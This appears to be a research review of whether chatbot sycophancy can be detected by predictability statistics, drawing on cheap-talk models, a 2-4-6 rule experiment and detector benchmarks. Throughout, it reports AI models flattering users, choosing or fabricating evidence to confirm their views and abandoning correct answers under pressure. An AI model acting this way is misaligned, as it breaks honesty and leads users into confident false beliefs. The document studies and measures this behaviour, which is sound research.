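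Agreement is evidence that a plan is good if the adviser would have been less likely to agree with a bad one. An adviser can meet this condition without separate facts by checking the user's reasons for flaws and agreeing after finding none. An adviser who does this and one who always agrees may both write "Looks good to me" in reply.

### Cheap talk and yes-men

Economists have studied how much an adviser can convey when its interests differ from the listener's. They call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

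*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that every game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages don't depend on the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing course alone. This is the only equilibrium in some games, such as one where the sender wants the receiver to say yes whatever the facts are. An adviser who wants every user to feel approved of is in much the same position.

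If the sender's bias is milder, some information gets through, but less precisely. Suppose the quality of a plan is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants to estimate it accurately, and the adviser wants the estimate to come out higher than the truth by an amount b. Exact reports aren't stable, since an adviser whose word the user took literally would overstate. In Wolitzky's version of the model, the adviser instead sorts plans into a few bands and reports only the band. The boundaries θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on satisfy

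θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

with the first at 0 and the last at 1. If b is 0.1, there are at most two bands. The adviser calls plans below 0.3 "poor" and all the others "promising", and the user takes these words to mean about 0.15 and 0.65. For a plan at exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the user to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

The adviser's word conveys 0.88 bits about quality in this case. If b is 0.05, three bands are possible and the figure rises to 1.40 bits. It falls to 0 only once the bias is large, at b = 0.25 or more, where only babbling is left. So a mild flatterer's "promising" still rules out the worst plans. People behave roughly like this in the laboratory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Cai and Wang in which senders conveyed less information when their preferences diverged from the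 receivers'.

Even a strongly biased adviser can be informative about things it has no stake in. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller wants to sell either of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which one is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a chatbot that would praise both a café and a bookshop might still give useful advice on which to open, if the user hasn't revealed a preference.

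These models assume a listener who knows the adviser's bias, and they don't explain why an adviser would want to agree. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derives the motive from how firms evaluate their staff. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the model with a boss who wants to know some number and pays an employee to investigate it. Nobody will learn the true value, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate. This encourages hard work as long as the employee can't find out what the boss thinks. Once he can, he is better rewarded for learning the boss's estimate than for investigating the problem. If he measures 60 but knows the boss thinks the answer is 40, his best report is 40. The boss then gets his own number back and may take it as confirmation.

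People who rate chatbot replies are often in the position of Prendergast's boss. They can't check the answer, so they compare it with what they already believe, and the prompt may state that belief. Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's boss ought to hide his opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views known. Chatbot users also make their views known when they ask what the model thinks of "my brilliant idea".

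Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honest reports from the employee. If they are right, subjective evaluation leads to conformity only under particular ways of rewarding people.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who, unlike the users discussed so far, doesn't know what kind of adviser they have. This user reasons perfectly from the evidence but believes that the chatbot's examples come from the world at large, when the chatbot actually picks them to match whatever the user has just proposed.

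The user starts with some data d₀ and a belief p(h | d₀) about each hypothesis h. They pick a hypothesis h\* in proportion to these beliefs and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and draw its next example from the true process. As such examples accumulated, the user would come to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example d₁ from p(d | h\*), the distribution that would hold if the user were right. The user then updates in the normal way:

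p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. To find where beliefs go on average, one weights each possible result by its probability. The chance that the chatbot produces d₁, allowing for every h\* the user might have named, is

Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀)

This is the same sum as the denominator above, so the two cancel. Adding up over all possible examples then leaves p(h | d₀), the user's starting belief, so on average the conversation does not move the user towards the truth.

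Individual users do change their minds, however. Suppose a user is equally unsure between two hypotheses, that 70% of new cafés succeed and that 30% do. Half of such users will propose the optimistic figure, and the chatbot will tell them success stories 70% of the time. A success story raises their belief in the optimistic figure to 0.7 and a failure lowers it to 0.3, so after one story it averages

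0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Among users who propose the pessimistic figure, belief in the optimistic one averages 0.42. The mean over both groups is still 0.50, but each group has become more confident in the figure it proposed. After ten stories in the expected proportion, seven successes and three failures, an optimist's belief reaches 0.97.

Each story produces 0.12 bits of Bayesian surprise in the user, although the stories contain no information about cafés in general. If 1,000 users each begin by giving the true hypothesis a 10% chance, about 100 will name it and become certain of it, and the other 900 of something false. The users' only mistake is about how the chatbot chose its examples, and a user who knew how it chose them would not change their beliefs.

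### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two", and then look for examples that fit it.

The researchers recruited 557 people online and had each play three rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, the participant saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the rest. Participants were split into five groups, and the chatbot's instructions differed for each group. The discovery rates below cover the 504 people who gave a final answer, which counted as correct only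 if its sole requirement was that the numbers be even.

| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's rule, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction, but told to validate the participant warmly | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's rule, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
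| Default | No instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% |

By contrast, participants' confidence rose between the first and third rounds by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. Among people who never found the rule, those who had the confirming chatbot ended 10.5 points more confident in a wrong answer.

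Examples that fit a participant's guess are very misleading. If the numbers run from 2 to 100, there are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, but only 48 go up by two. A participant who thinks the chatbot picks at random from everything the true rule allows should therefore find 8-10-12 about 2,600 times more likely under "goes up by two" than under "all even". But a single random even sequence will almost certainly refute "goes up by two". The disconfirming sequences may have helped less because some of them, like 2-8-14, still suggest another rule that is too narrow, such as equal steps.

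The fivefold difference between the random and default chatbots is statistically clear (23.6 points, 95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), but the comparison was exploratory. The researchers had predicted that people would find the rule less often with either the confirming or the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The difference was not statistically significant for the confirming chatbot (p = 0.143) and was only just significant for the default chatbot, on a one-sided test.

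More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. This difference can't explain the main result, since the random group's discovery rate would be about 25% even if every dropout had failed. The task is a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medical or financial questions.

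Batista and Griffiths didn't measure surprisal, but it would probably have ranked the confirming and random chatbots correctly. A sequence chosen uniformly from the 48 that go up by two has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, and one chosen uniformly from all 125,000 has 16.9. In this puzzle, a sequence that the participant's guess makes predictable also can't correct that guess. This link is unusually close because a sequence of three numbers has no tone, phrasing or reasons.

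### From low information back to sycophancy

The mathematics does support one inference from predictable text. For any adviser,

I(T; R | X) ≤ H(R | X)

where H(R | X) is the entropy of the replies given the prompt. If someone could predict every reply exactly from the prompt, the replies would tell that person nothing. This is sound, but it is a long way from a sycophancy detector.

The entropy has to reflect the user's uncertainty. A strong scoring model can predict facts the user doesn't know, so a reply can get a low information score because it is correct, even when it tells the user something new.

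Low information about T also has causes other than sycophancy. An adviser who rejects every plan conveys 0 bits, just like one who approves every plan. So does an honest adviser who knows nothing relevant, since a reply can't reveal more about the fact than the adviser knows:

I(T; R | X) ≤ I(T; K | X)

A reply can also be hard to predict and still carry no information about the fact. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge trying to tell an expert, who knows the truth, from a quack, who knows nothing. The model is meant to describe a person choosing between two chatbots' answers. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack copies the expert's overall distribution of messages exactly. Their messages are equally unpredictable, but only the expert's correlate with the truth. The judge can spot the quack only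 when a message conflicts with something the judge already knows.

Hörner and Onuchic also give the weak hypothesis some support. When they drop the assumption that all states of the world are equally likely, the quack begins to pander, avoiding extreme claims and making claims the judge will find plausible. Safe, unsurprising messages then become somewhat more typical of the quack, although an expert also sends them when they are true.

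A sycophantic chatbot with relevant information is harder to detect, because it can select facts that support the user's opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which supports the correct answer with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the user's stated opinion, and in the basic version it may make up evidence.

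When the chatbot was always sycophantic and the user didn't suspect it, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point within 100 rounds. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, particularly when it was very sycophantic, because they noticed the pattern and stopped updating. This follows from the I(T; R | X) = 0 argument, with the user inferring the chatbot's policy from many replies. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, their risk of reaching a confident false belief was still above the impartial baseline, because it was informative often enough that they kept updating on its replies.

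Chandra and colleagues also simulated a "factual" sycophant, which only reports true evidence. If the user states the wrong answer, this chatbot can still find a true fact to support it 64% of the time. For an initially undecided user who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses facts, each reply carries about 0.038 bits. The impartial chatbot's replies carry 0.029, because it reports one fact without looking at the other. So the sycophant can be more informative, and the harm comes from the user not knowing how it selects facts. Among users who suspected sycophancy, the factual version caused more false certainty than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces.

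Real chatbots seem closer to this biased but knowledgeable adviser than to one who always agrees. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected this to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

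Talking to the chatbot instead brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that extra time to think explained the change in choices, so the replies probably conveyed something about the right answer. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the 29-point gap grew to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank, but people's choices were still no more polarised than those of people without a chatbot.

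## Do predictability measures match what people find informative?

The hypothesis that sycophantic replies can be detected by how little information they contain depends on having a measure that tracks informativeness. Several research groups have compared such measures with people's ratings of informativeness. None of them labelled sycophancy, and most studied people talking to each other rather than to a chatbot, so their results can undermine the hypothesis more easily than support it.

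### Rating contributions to a discussion

Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, define conversational information gain as how far a contribution advances a group's understanding of its topic, given what the group has already heard. They chose 80 segments from ten televised debates and ten community meetings about the future of Durham, and had people rate each contribution from 1 to 4:

- 1 (no gain): it repeats earlier points or gets in the way.
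- 2 (minimal): it makes a small clarification.
- 3 (incremental): it adds evidence, details or a mechanism within the existing view of the topic.
- 4 (insightful): it introduces a new idea or changes how the group sees the question.

In their example, a debater who simply says that the other side is wrong scores 1. Unsupported disagreement therefore scores as low as unsupported agreement would.

Agreement between raters was 0.589 for the debates and 0.567 for the meetings. Before rating a contribution, each person read the three preceding contributions and a summary of the earlier discussion. The researchers left out moderators' turns and most contributions of only a few words, so the data don't include the bare "Yes", the clearest case of shallow agreement.

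### Counting claims

Chen and colleagues also built an automatic measure that keeps a running list, called a semantic memory, of what each speaker has claimed. First, a language model (GPT-5-mini) splits each contribution into separate claims. It replaces pronouns with what they refer to and removes hedges, so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high".

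The system then looks for similar claims already in the memory and tests for entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing in both directions shows whether the new claim is equivalent to the old one, more specific, less specific, contradictory or unrelated. Suppose a speaker has already said that a café will open in May:

| New claim by the same speaker | Relation to the old claim | Action |
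|---|---|---|
| May is when the café opens | Equivalent | Discard |
| The café will open this year | Less specific | Discard |
| The café will open on 3 May | More specific | Update, by merging the two |
| The café will open in June | Contradictory | Update, by replacing the old claim |
| The rent is £2,000 a month | Unrelated | Add |

Every addition or update counts as one memory change. The system applies these rules only to claims by the same speaker. It always adds a claim from a different speaker, even if it repeats someone else's, to record who believes what.

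### Length as a rival explanation

The researchers correlated this count and some simpler measures with the average human rating of each contribution. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Memory changes, counting only relevant contributions | 0.726 |
| All memory changes | 0.720 |
| Claims extracted | 0.713 |
| Length in tokens | 0.697 |
| Summed surprisal | 0.678 |
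| Words new to the discussion | 0.601 |
| Names of people, places, organisations and so on | 0.466 |
| Mean word specificity (how rare the words are within the discussion) | 0.223 |

Summed surprisal predicted ratings slightly worse than length alone, which anyone can compute without a language model. The sum is length multiplied by average surprisal per token, so if the average had helped to identify informative contributions, one would expect the sum to predict ratings better than length does. People understandably find longer contributions more informative, since these have more room for evidence, so a correlation of 0.678 isn't evidence that unpredictability matters.

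Length is a problem for the claim-based measures too, because longer contributions usually contain more claims. Relevant memory changes account for 53% of the variation in ratings and length for 49%. The entailment test is the most elaborate part of the system, but using it to discard redundant claims raised the correlation only from 0.713 to 0.720. This may be partly because the system never discards a claim for repeating another speaker.

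The raters read summaries drawn from the same memory that the system uses to count changes, which may have favoured the memory measures. To check for this, Chen and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings by GPT-5, which read the full transcript instead of a summary. All memory changes again had a correlation of 0.720, compared with 0.691 for summed surprisal and 0.687 for length. This is reassuring, but GPT-5 is closely related to the model that extracted the claims and may use similar criteria for what counts as a claim.

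Their surprisal figures came from a small scoring model, Llama-3.2-3B. The paper defines each word's surprisal given the words before it but doesn't specify whether those include earlier speakers' turns. If they don't, the study didn't test surprisal conditioned on earlier turns, which might have done better.

### Surprisal per word

One way to correct for length is to average surprisal over words. *Did You Get It?* (Maës, Boudraa and colleagues, 2024) compared such averages with expert judgements of French conversations in which pairs of people talked about whatever they liked. Four experts read 27 segments and marked each utterance as containing major information, secondary information, or little or none.

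The researchers found no correlation between these labels and average surprisal per word, which they call entropy. Average surprisal had almost the same distribution for informative and uninformative utterances, and most of its highest peaks were in utterances the experts had marked as uninformative.

The experts often disagreed with each other, with agreement of 0.34 on the three-level scale and 0.45 on whether an utterance was informative at all. Noisy labels weaken any correlation, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because another method matched the labels reasonably well. Maës and colleagues had language models summarise each segment, then scored utterances by their similarity to the summary. Agreement between these scores and the experts' combined labels reached about 0.5. Unlike surprisal, a summary reflects a judgement about what mattered in the conversation.

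*Shared knowledge in natural conversations* (Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache, 2022), an earlier study of the same recordings, helps to explain the failure. It found that most of the words with the highest surprisal were nouns, especially proper nouns. Many were names of nearby places or of people both speakers knew. The scoring model gave these words a low probability, but they told the listener nothing new. Most short acknowledgements, such as "yes" and "okay", had below-average surprisal. Surprisal therefore seems to pick out this kind of shallow agreement, but a list of stock phrases would pick it out about as well.

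Averaging also introduces its own length effect. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) examined mentions of people and things in texts and found that longer mentions had lower average surprisal, because they contain more predictable words such as "of" and "the". It also found only a weak link between surprisal and how important a person or thing was to the text.

Surprisal does better at detecting unusual wording. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), its correlation with people's ratings of metaphor novelty reached 0.42, and its best AUROC was 82%. But a reply can use a new metaphor without adding information, as the café reply about new cathedrals does.

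These results count most against using predictability measures to judge individual replies. *Locating strongly informative utterances in conversation using multimodal cues* (Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache, 2025) concludes that surprisal averages are adequate for exploring general patterns but less so for locating particular events.

### Ratings of chatbot replies

Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023) ran the test closest to the hypothesis's setting in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?* A decoding algorithm is the rule for choosing each word from a language model's probabilities. One rule always takes the most likely word, while others pick at random among the more likely ones.

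The researchers used several of these rules to generate replies to small talk with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They showed raters 194 conversations with four candidate replies each. Three people rated each reply, for a total of 2,328 sets of ratings. The raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to three questions: whether the reply was related to the conversation, encouraged the conversation to continue, and was interesting, meaning that it presented engaging or new information.

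Average surprisal, computed with the conversation as context, was barely correlated with the three ratings: −0.01 for interest, −0.13 for relatedness, and −0.10 for encouraging the conversation to continue. So less predictable replies were no more interesting and were slightly more likely to be off topic.

When Venkatraman and colleagues divided the replies into 12 ranges of surprisal, they found little sign of a relationship within any of them. This check matters because an overall correlation near zero could hide a curve, for example if people were bored by very predictable replies and confused by very unpredictable ones. Only one of the 36 correlations was marked as significant (−0.27 for interest, in the range from 2.0 to 2.4), and chance alone would produce one or two. The largest correlations, up to 0.83, were in the highest range. With the 13 replies listed there, they should be significant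 too, but the table doesn't mark them, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

Among replies with very low or very high average surprisal, people tended to prefer those in which surprisal was spread unevenly. In one conversation, a speaker introduces herself and asks how the other person is. The reply "i'm doing well. how are you?" has nearly even surprisal and got the lowest score for interest. A reply that mentioned having just come back from volunteering was less even and got the highest. An average over the whole reply can easily hide a single interesting detail like this among predictable words. Some of the ranges contained very few replies, so this is more a promising idea than an established result.

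The interest rating combined how engaging a reply was with how much new information it gave, and people may find flattery engaging. GPT-2 was a weak chatbot by current standards, and some of its unpredictable replies were incoherent. Surprisal might track interest better in a modern model whose replies all make sense, but this study provides no evidence that it would.

### Repetition in human conversation

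A low score may reflect how far a conversation has progressed rather than a lack of content. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) analysed 187 transcribed conversations between pairs of British speakers. They looked for phrases of at least three words, such as "might not be" or "lock the door", that occurred three or more times in a conversation.

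These phrases averaged 62% lower surprisal per word than the rest of the utterance. The reduction was 42% the first time a phrase appeared and 68% when it was repeated. For repeated phrases that contained a specific noun, it was 81%. The effect was strongest when the previous use was recent. Average surprisal also fell over a conversation, most steeply in the first ten utterances.

Repeated phrases had lower surprisal partly because the scoring model kept learning from each conversation as it read. Giulianelli and colleagues consider this realistic because human listeners adapt too, and the researchers interpret repetition as a cooperative strategy that saves both speakers effort. They didn't ask anyone to rate how informative the utterances were, so the study shows that ordinary repetition lowers surprisal, but not that listeners learn less from it.

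If conversations with chatbots follow the same pattern, a detector that relies on low surprisal could appear to work even if surprisal and sycophancy are unrelated at any given point in a conversation. Most of the sycophantic failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' stress tests came late in the conversation, when replies would also be more predictable. A fair test would compare replies of similar length from the same stage of the conversation.

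### Novelty and relevance

People evidently respond to something that surprisal doesn't measure. In a second version of their task, Chen and colleagues asked people to rate separately a contribution's novelty, its relevance to the topic, and its scope, meaning how far its implications extend beyond the case at hand. Novelty and relevance both helped predict the overall rating after allowing for length, but scope added almost nothing. Novelty was more useful than relevance in the debates, and less useful in the community meetings.

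They then had GPT-5 score every extracted claim on the same three aspects and tried various ways of combining the scores. The most accurate method averaged the two highest claim scores on each aspect, then took the lowest of the three averages. Its predictions differed from the human ratings by 0.58 points on average. Methods that gave more weight to the highest-scoring aspect did worst. A contribution was therefore about as informative as its weakest aspect. In a debate about gun control, for example, the remark that Seattle is a hard place to drive in may be new to everyone, but it's irrelevant and doesn't advance the debate.

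Taking the lowest aspect may have worked well partly because overall gain tended to get low ratings. When one of the researchers rated a whole session of 198 utterances, the averages were 3.04 for relevance, 2.29 for scope, 2.02 for novelty and 1.88 for overall gain. With ratings like these, taking the lowest aspect brings predictions closer to the average overall rating, whether or not people judge contributions by their weakest aspect. It's also odd that a rule that includes scope did so well when scope itself predicted so little. The evidence that novelty and relevance both matter is stronger than the evidence for the exact rule for combining them.

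Judging novelty also requires knowing what came before. When GPT-5 rated the debates knowing only the topic, its novelty scores differed by an average of 0.76 points from those it gave with a summary and the preceding turns. Its relevance scores differed by only 0.15. A detector that reads a reply without its prompt can't tell whether the reply merely repeats the prompt, though it can perhaps judge whether the reply is on topic.

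### Counting the claims in a flattering reply

Claim counting tracked human ratings better than surprisal did. An example worked by hand, not taken from the study, can illustrate how it would treat flattery. The user in the café example has made three claims: they want to quit their job, they want to open a café, and they have four months' savings. The chatbot replies, "Genius! Cafés are the new cathedrals, and someone with your instincts will have queues outside by spring."

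The extraction step looks for implied claims as well as explicit ones, and would probably produce four:

1. The user's plan is genius.
2. Cafés are the new cathedrals.
3. The user has good instincts.
4. The café will have queues outside by spring.

None of these four claims repeats, refines or contradicts anything in the prompt, so the system adds them all. The warning that four months may be too short, because many new cafés lose money for longer, contains only two claims, so by this count the flattery is twice as informative. The system would also delete the word "may", making the warning sound more certain than it was.

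The original rules have a further problem with echoes. Because the chatbot and the user are different speakers, the system would add all three of the user's own claims again when the chatbot repeats them. An obvious fix is to compare each claim in the reply with the user's claims as well:

| Reply | Claims | Changes under the original rules | Changes after comparison with the user's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
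| Stock phrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Echo | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Warning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lavish praise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With this change, claim counting ranks the warning above the stock phrase and the echo, and it would catch a paraphrased echo that has high surprisal. But it still ranks the lavish praise first. Requiring relevance doesn't help much, since at least three of the claims in the praise are about the user or the café. The count also doesn't distinguish between a reply that corrects a user's factual mistake and one that adds detail to it, since each would produce an update.

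The system checks whether each claim is new, but not whether it is true or whether the chatbot had any grounds for it.

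## Predictability statistics tested as sycophancy detectors

Testing the hypothesis directly requires replies labeled for sycophancy and a predictability score for each reply. Two studies from 2026 have both, though they included the scores only as simple baselines for more elaborate detectors. One study scored replies without the prompt, and the other scored them with it.

### Reversed verdicts in everyday advice

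Jiang and colleagues studied a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a stable opinion because the user has stated the opposite preference. They chose 600 topics with two defensible sides, from areas such as food, personal finance and relationships. They asked a model 30 times whether each topic was good or bad, and required every reply to open with a one-line verdict. If at least 24 of the 30 verdicts agreed, the majority verdict became the model's "anchor", its stance when the user states no preference. Otherwise they dropped the topic for that model.

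They then opened new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference, without giving any argument, and asked the same question another 30 times. A reply counted as sycophantic if it sided with the user rather than keeping to the anchor. In their example, a model consistently says that cleaning up after pets is good, but calls it bad once the user says they dislike it.

Seventeen models produced 290,460 replies to these challenges. Reversal rates ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Reversals were more common on education (39%) than on health (13%) or the environment (7%).

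Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The filter accepts a topic on which the model gave the minority verdict in up to 6 of 30 neutral replies, so the model might "reverse" 20% of the time with no influence from the user. Most anchors are probably much more consistent than that, but for a model with a 5% reversal rate, even a little ordinary variation could explain many of the reversals. Mislabelled chance reversals push every detector's AUROC towards 50%.

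The predictability scores came from a large version of GPT-2, which read each reply without the prompt. Jiang and colleagues borrowed four statistics from research on detecting machine-written text:

- Likelihood is the average log probability of the reply's tokens, which is surprisal per token with the sign reversed.
- Log-rank uses each token's position in the scoring model's ordered list of guesses instead of its probability.
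- LRR is the ratio of likelihood to log-rank.
- Entropy is how uncertain the scoring model was before each token, whichever token came next.

The table gives their AUROCs for each model family, along with those of two detectors trained on labelled replies. One used the frequencies of words and short character strings. The other was RoBERTa-large, a language model the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

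| Detector | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | GPT | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50.9% | 52.6% | 57.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 53.1% |
| Log-rank | 49.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% | 48.6% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| LRR | 49.3% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 51.2% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Entropy | 48.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 45.6% | 59.3% | 51.9% |
| Word frequencies | 68.1% | 62.3% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
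| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 88.1% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 59.7% | 70.1% |

The four predictability statistics were about as accurate as guessing, at 49.7% to 51.9%, when the researchers used them to make yes-or-no decisions. The direction of the relationship also varies between models. Entropy scored 59.3% on Gemini's replies and 45.6% on GPT's, so a rule that helps slightly with Gemini would do worse than chance with GPT. These scores moved by only one or two points when the researchers resampled the test topics.

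RoBERTa-large reached 88.1% on the Mistral models, so the replies do contain a usable signal. Jiang and colleagues also found that models which reversed more often were easier to detect, and they suggest that such models flatter in a more templated way. Templates ought to be predictable, which would fit the hypothesis, but likelihood reached only 52.6% on the same Mistral replies. RoBERTa-large therefore probably did not learn that sycophantic text is more predictable in general.

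The classifiers learned patterns that were partly specific to each model family. A smaller version of RoBERTa averaged 66.7% on the family it had trained on and 59.5% on the others. Training on more models helped, and a detector trained on all nine open models reached 79.5% on the GPT family. The 70.1% in the table is therefore not an upper limit on what can be detected from a reply's text.

### What reply-only scoring leaves out

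These results are evidence against surprisal as a detector when it's computed from the reply alone. They are much weaker evidence about information gain over the prompt, because GPT-2 wasn't given the prompt. In the invented figures for the café, the echo had 60 bits of surprisal without the prompt and the warning had 70. With the prompt, they had 15 and 45, so the gap between them grew from 10 bits to 30.

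The instructions to the models also suppressed echoes and stock compliments, the replies that low information gain should be best at catching. Jiang and colleagues told the models not to open by mentioning, repeating or addressing the user's preference, so that each reply would read like an answer to a neutral question. This was sensible for their purpose because it stopped detectors from succeeding through giveaway phrases such as "Your preference is valid because".

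Reply-only scoring may even make sycophantic replies look slightly less predictable, which could cancel a tendency in the other direction. By design, a sycophantic reply in this dataset gives the verdict that the model rarely gives when asked neutrally, such as that cleaning up after pets is bad. A scoring model that can't see the user's preference should assign that verdict a lower probability. The trained classifiers may also have been detecting unusual opinions as well as sycophancy.

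### Likelihood under the user's own prompt

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing conditional surprisal. Their main project was to group a model's internal features into functional units and use them to detect several kinds of failure, including sycophancy. One of their baselines was perplexity, which is another way of expressing surprisal per token:

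perplexity = 2^(surprisal per token in bits)

The café warning, at 2.5 bits per token, would have a perplexity of 5.7, and the echo, at 0.75, would have 1.7.

The tests used two sets of questions from Sharma and colleagues. In the "answer" set, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the reply is sycophantic if the model replaces a correct answer with the user's. In the "feedback" set, the model assesses an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution that the user claims to have written or to like. The reply is sycophantic if it's more flattering than the assessment the model gives when the user makes no such claim. The model that wrote each reply also scored it, with the user's prompt included in the input.

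| Model | Perplexity AUROC, answer set | Perplexity AUROC, feedback set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma2-9B-IT | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 53.9% |

Including the prompt didn't rescue the statistic. Sycophancy was hard for every method in the study, however, and even the best detectors, which read the models' internal activity, reached only 62% to 70%. (Such detectors don't always beat text. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), they did so on one model and lost on another.)

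The perplexity baseline isn't quite conditional surprisal. For the answer set, it combined four numbers:

- the perplexity of the reply
- the average perplexity of the correct answer and the user's wrong answer
- the reply's perplexity minus that average
- the size of the gap between the two answers' perplexities, ignoring which was larger

The baseline therefore needed an answer key. Conditional surprisal alone would probably have done no better, since the reply's perplexity was one of the four inputs. A classifier trained on labelled examples can also use a relationship in either direction, so an AUROC of 57% doesn't show that the sycophantic replies were more predictable.

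A small example shows why these numbers carry so little information about sycophancy. Suppose a user wrongly says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model replies with just the name of a city. One model agrees and answers "Sydney", which has a perplexity of 2, while "Canberra" has 3. Another model answers "Canberra", which has a perplexity of 2, while "Sydney" has 3. In both cases the reply has a perplexity of 2, the average is 2.5, the reply is 0.5 below the average and the gap is 1. No classifier could separate the two replies using these four inputs, because they show that each model gave the answer with the lower perplexity but not whether that answer was the true one or the user's.

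The weak results don't seem to come from a careless implementation. Sun and colleagues used the same four-number method to detect social bias in multiple-choice questions, replacing the right and wrong answers with two stereotype-relevant options. It averaged 88.3% on Gemma2-2B and 73.3% on Gemma2-9B-IT. Likelihood can evidently reveal some failures in these models, though not sycophancy.

Sun and colleagues point out the more basic limitation that likelihood can't directly distinguish social compliance from a legitimate change of mind. Suppose the café owner mentions a signed contract to supply a nearby office with lunches. A more favourable reply is now easier to predict and better justified. If the owner instead says how much the plan means to them, a favourable reply may become just as predictable with no new reason to give it. Conditional surprisal could be the same in both cases.

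The three models are also a poor guide to current chatbots. They date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, and two are base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants.

### Entropy and perplexity in long conversations

Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) assumed in *TRUTH DECAY* that predictable text is a sign of sycophancy. They describe low entropy as repetitive, safe wording that often occurs in sycophantic replies, such as "That's a great idea!", and associate high perplexity with independence and critical thought. They adopted these definitions in advance and didn't design their experiments to check them.

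They asked Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions, then pressed them to accept a wrong answer in up to seven follow-up messages. In some conversations, the simulated user simply asserted the wrong answer or said they preferred it. In others, the user gave a rationale that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.

Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in entropy or perplexity across the three models. Entropy was higher when the user supplied rationales. It also rose during a conversation, while accuracy usually fell. On difficult academic questions, when the user kept saying that they preferred a wrong answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy dropped from 53% after the first follow-up to 40% after the seventh, GPT-4o-mini's from 49% to 27%, and Llama's from 29% to 5%. So the replies tended to become more varied as the models gave in to the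 user, the opposite of what the assumption would suggest.

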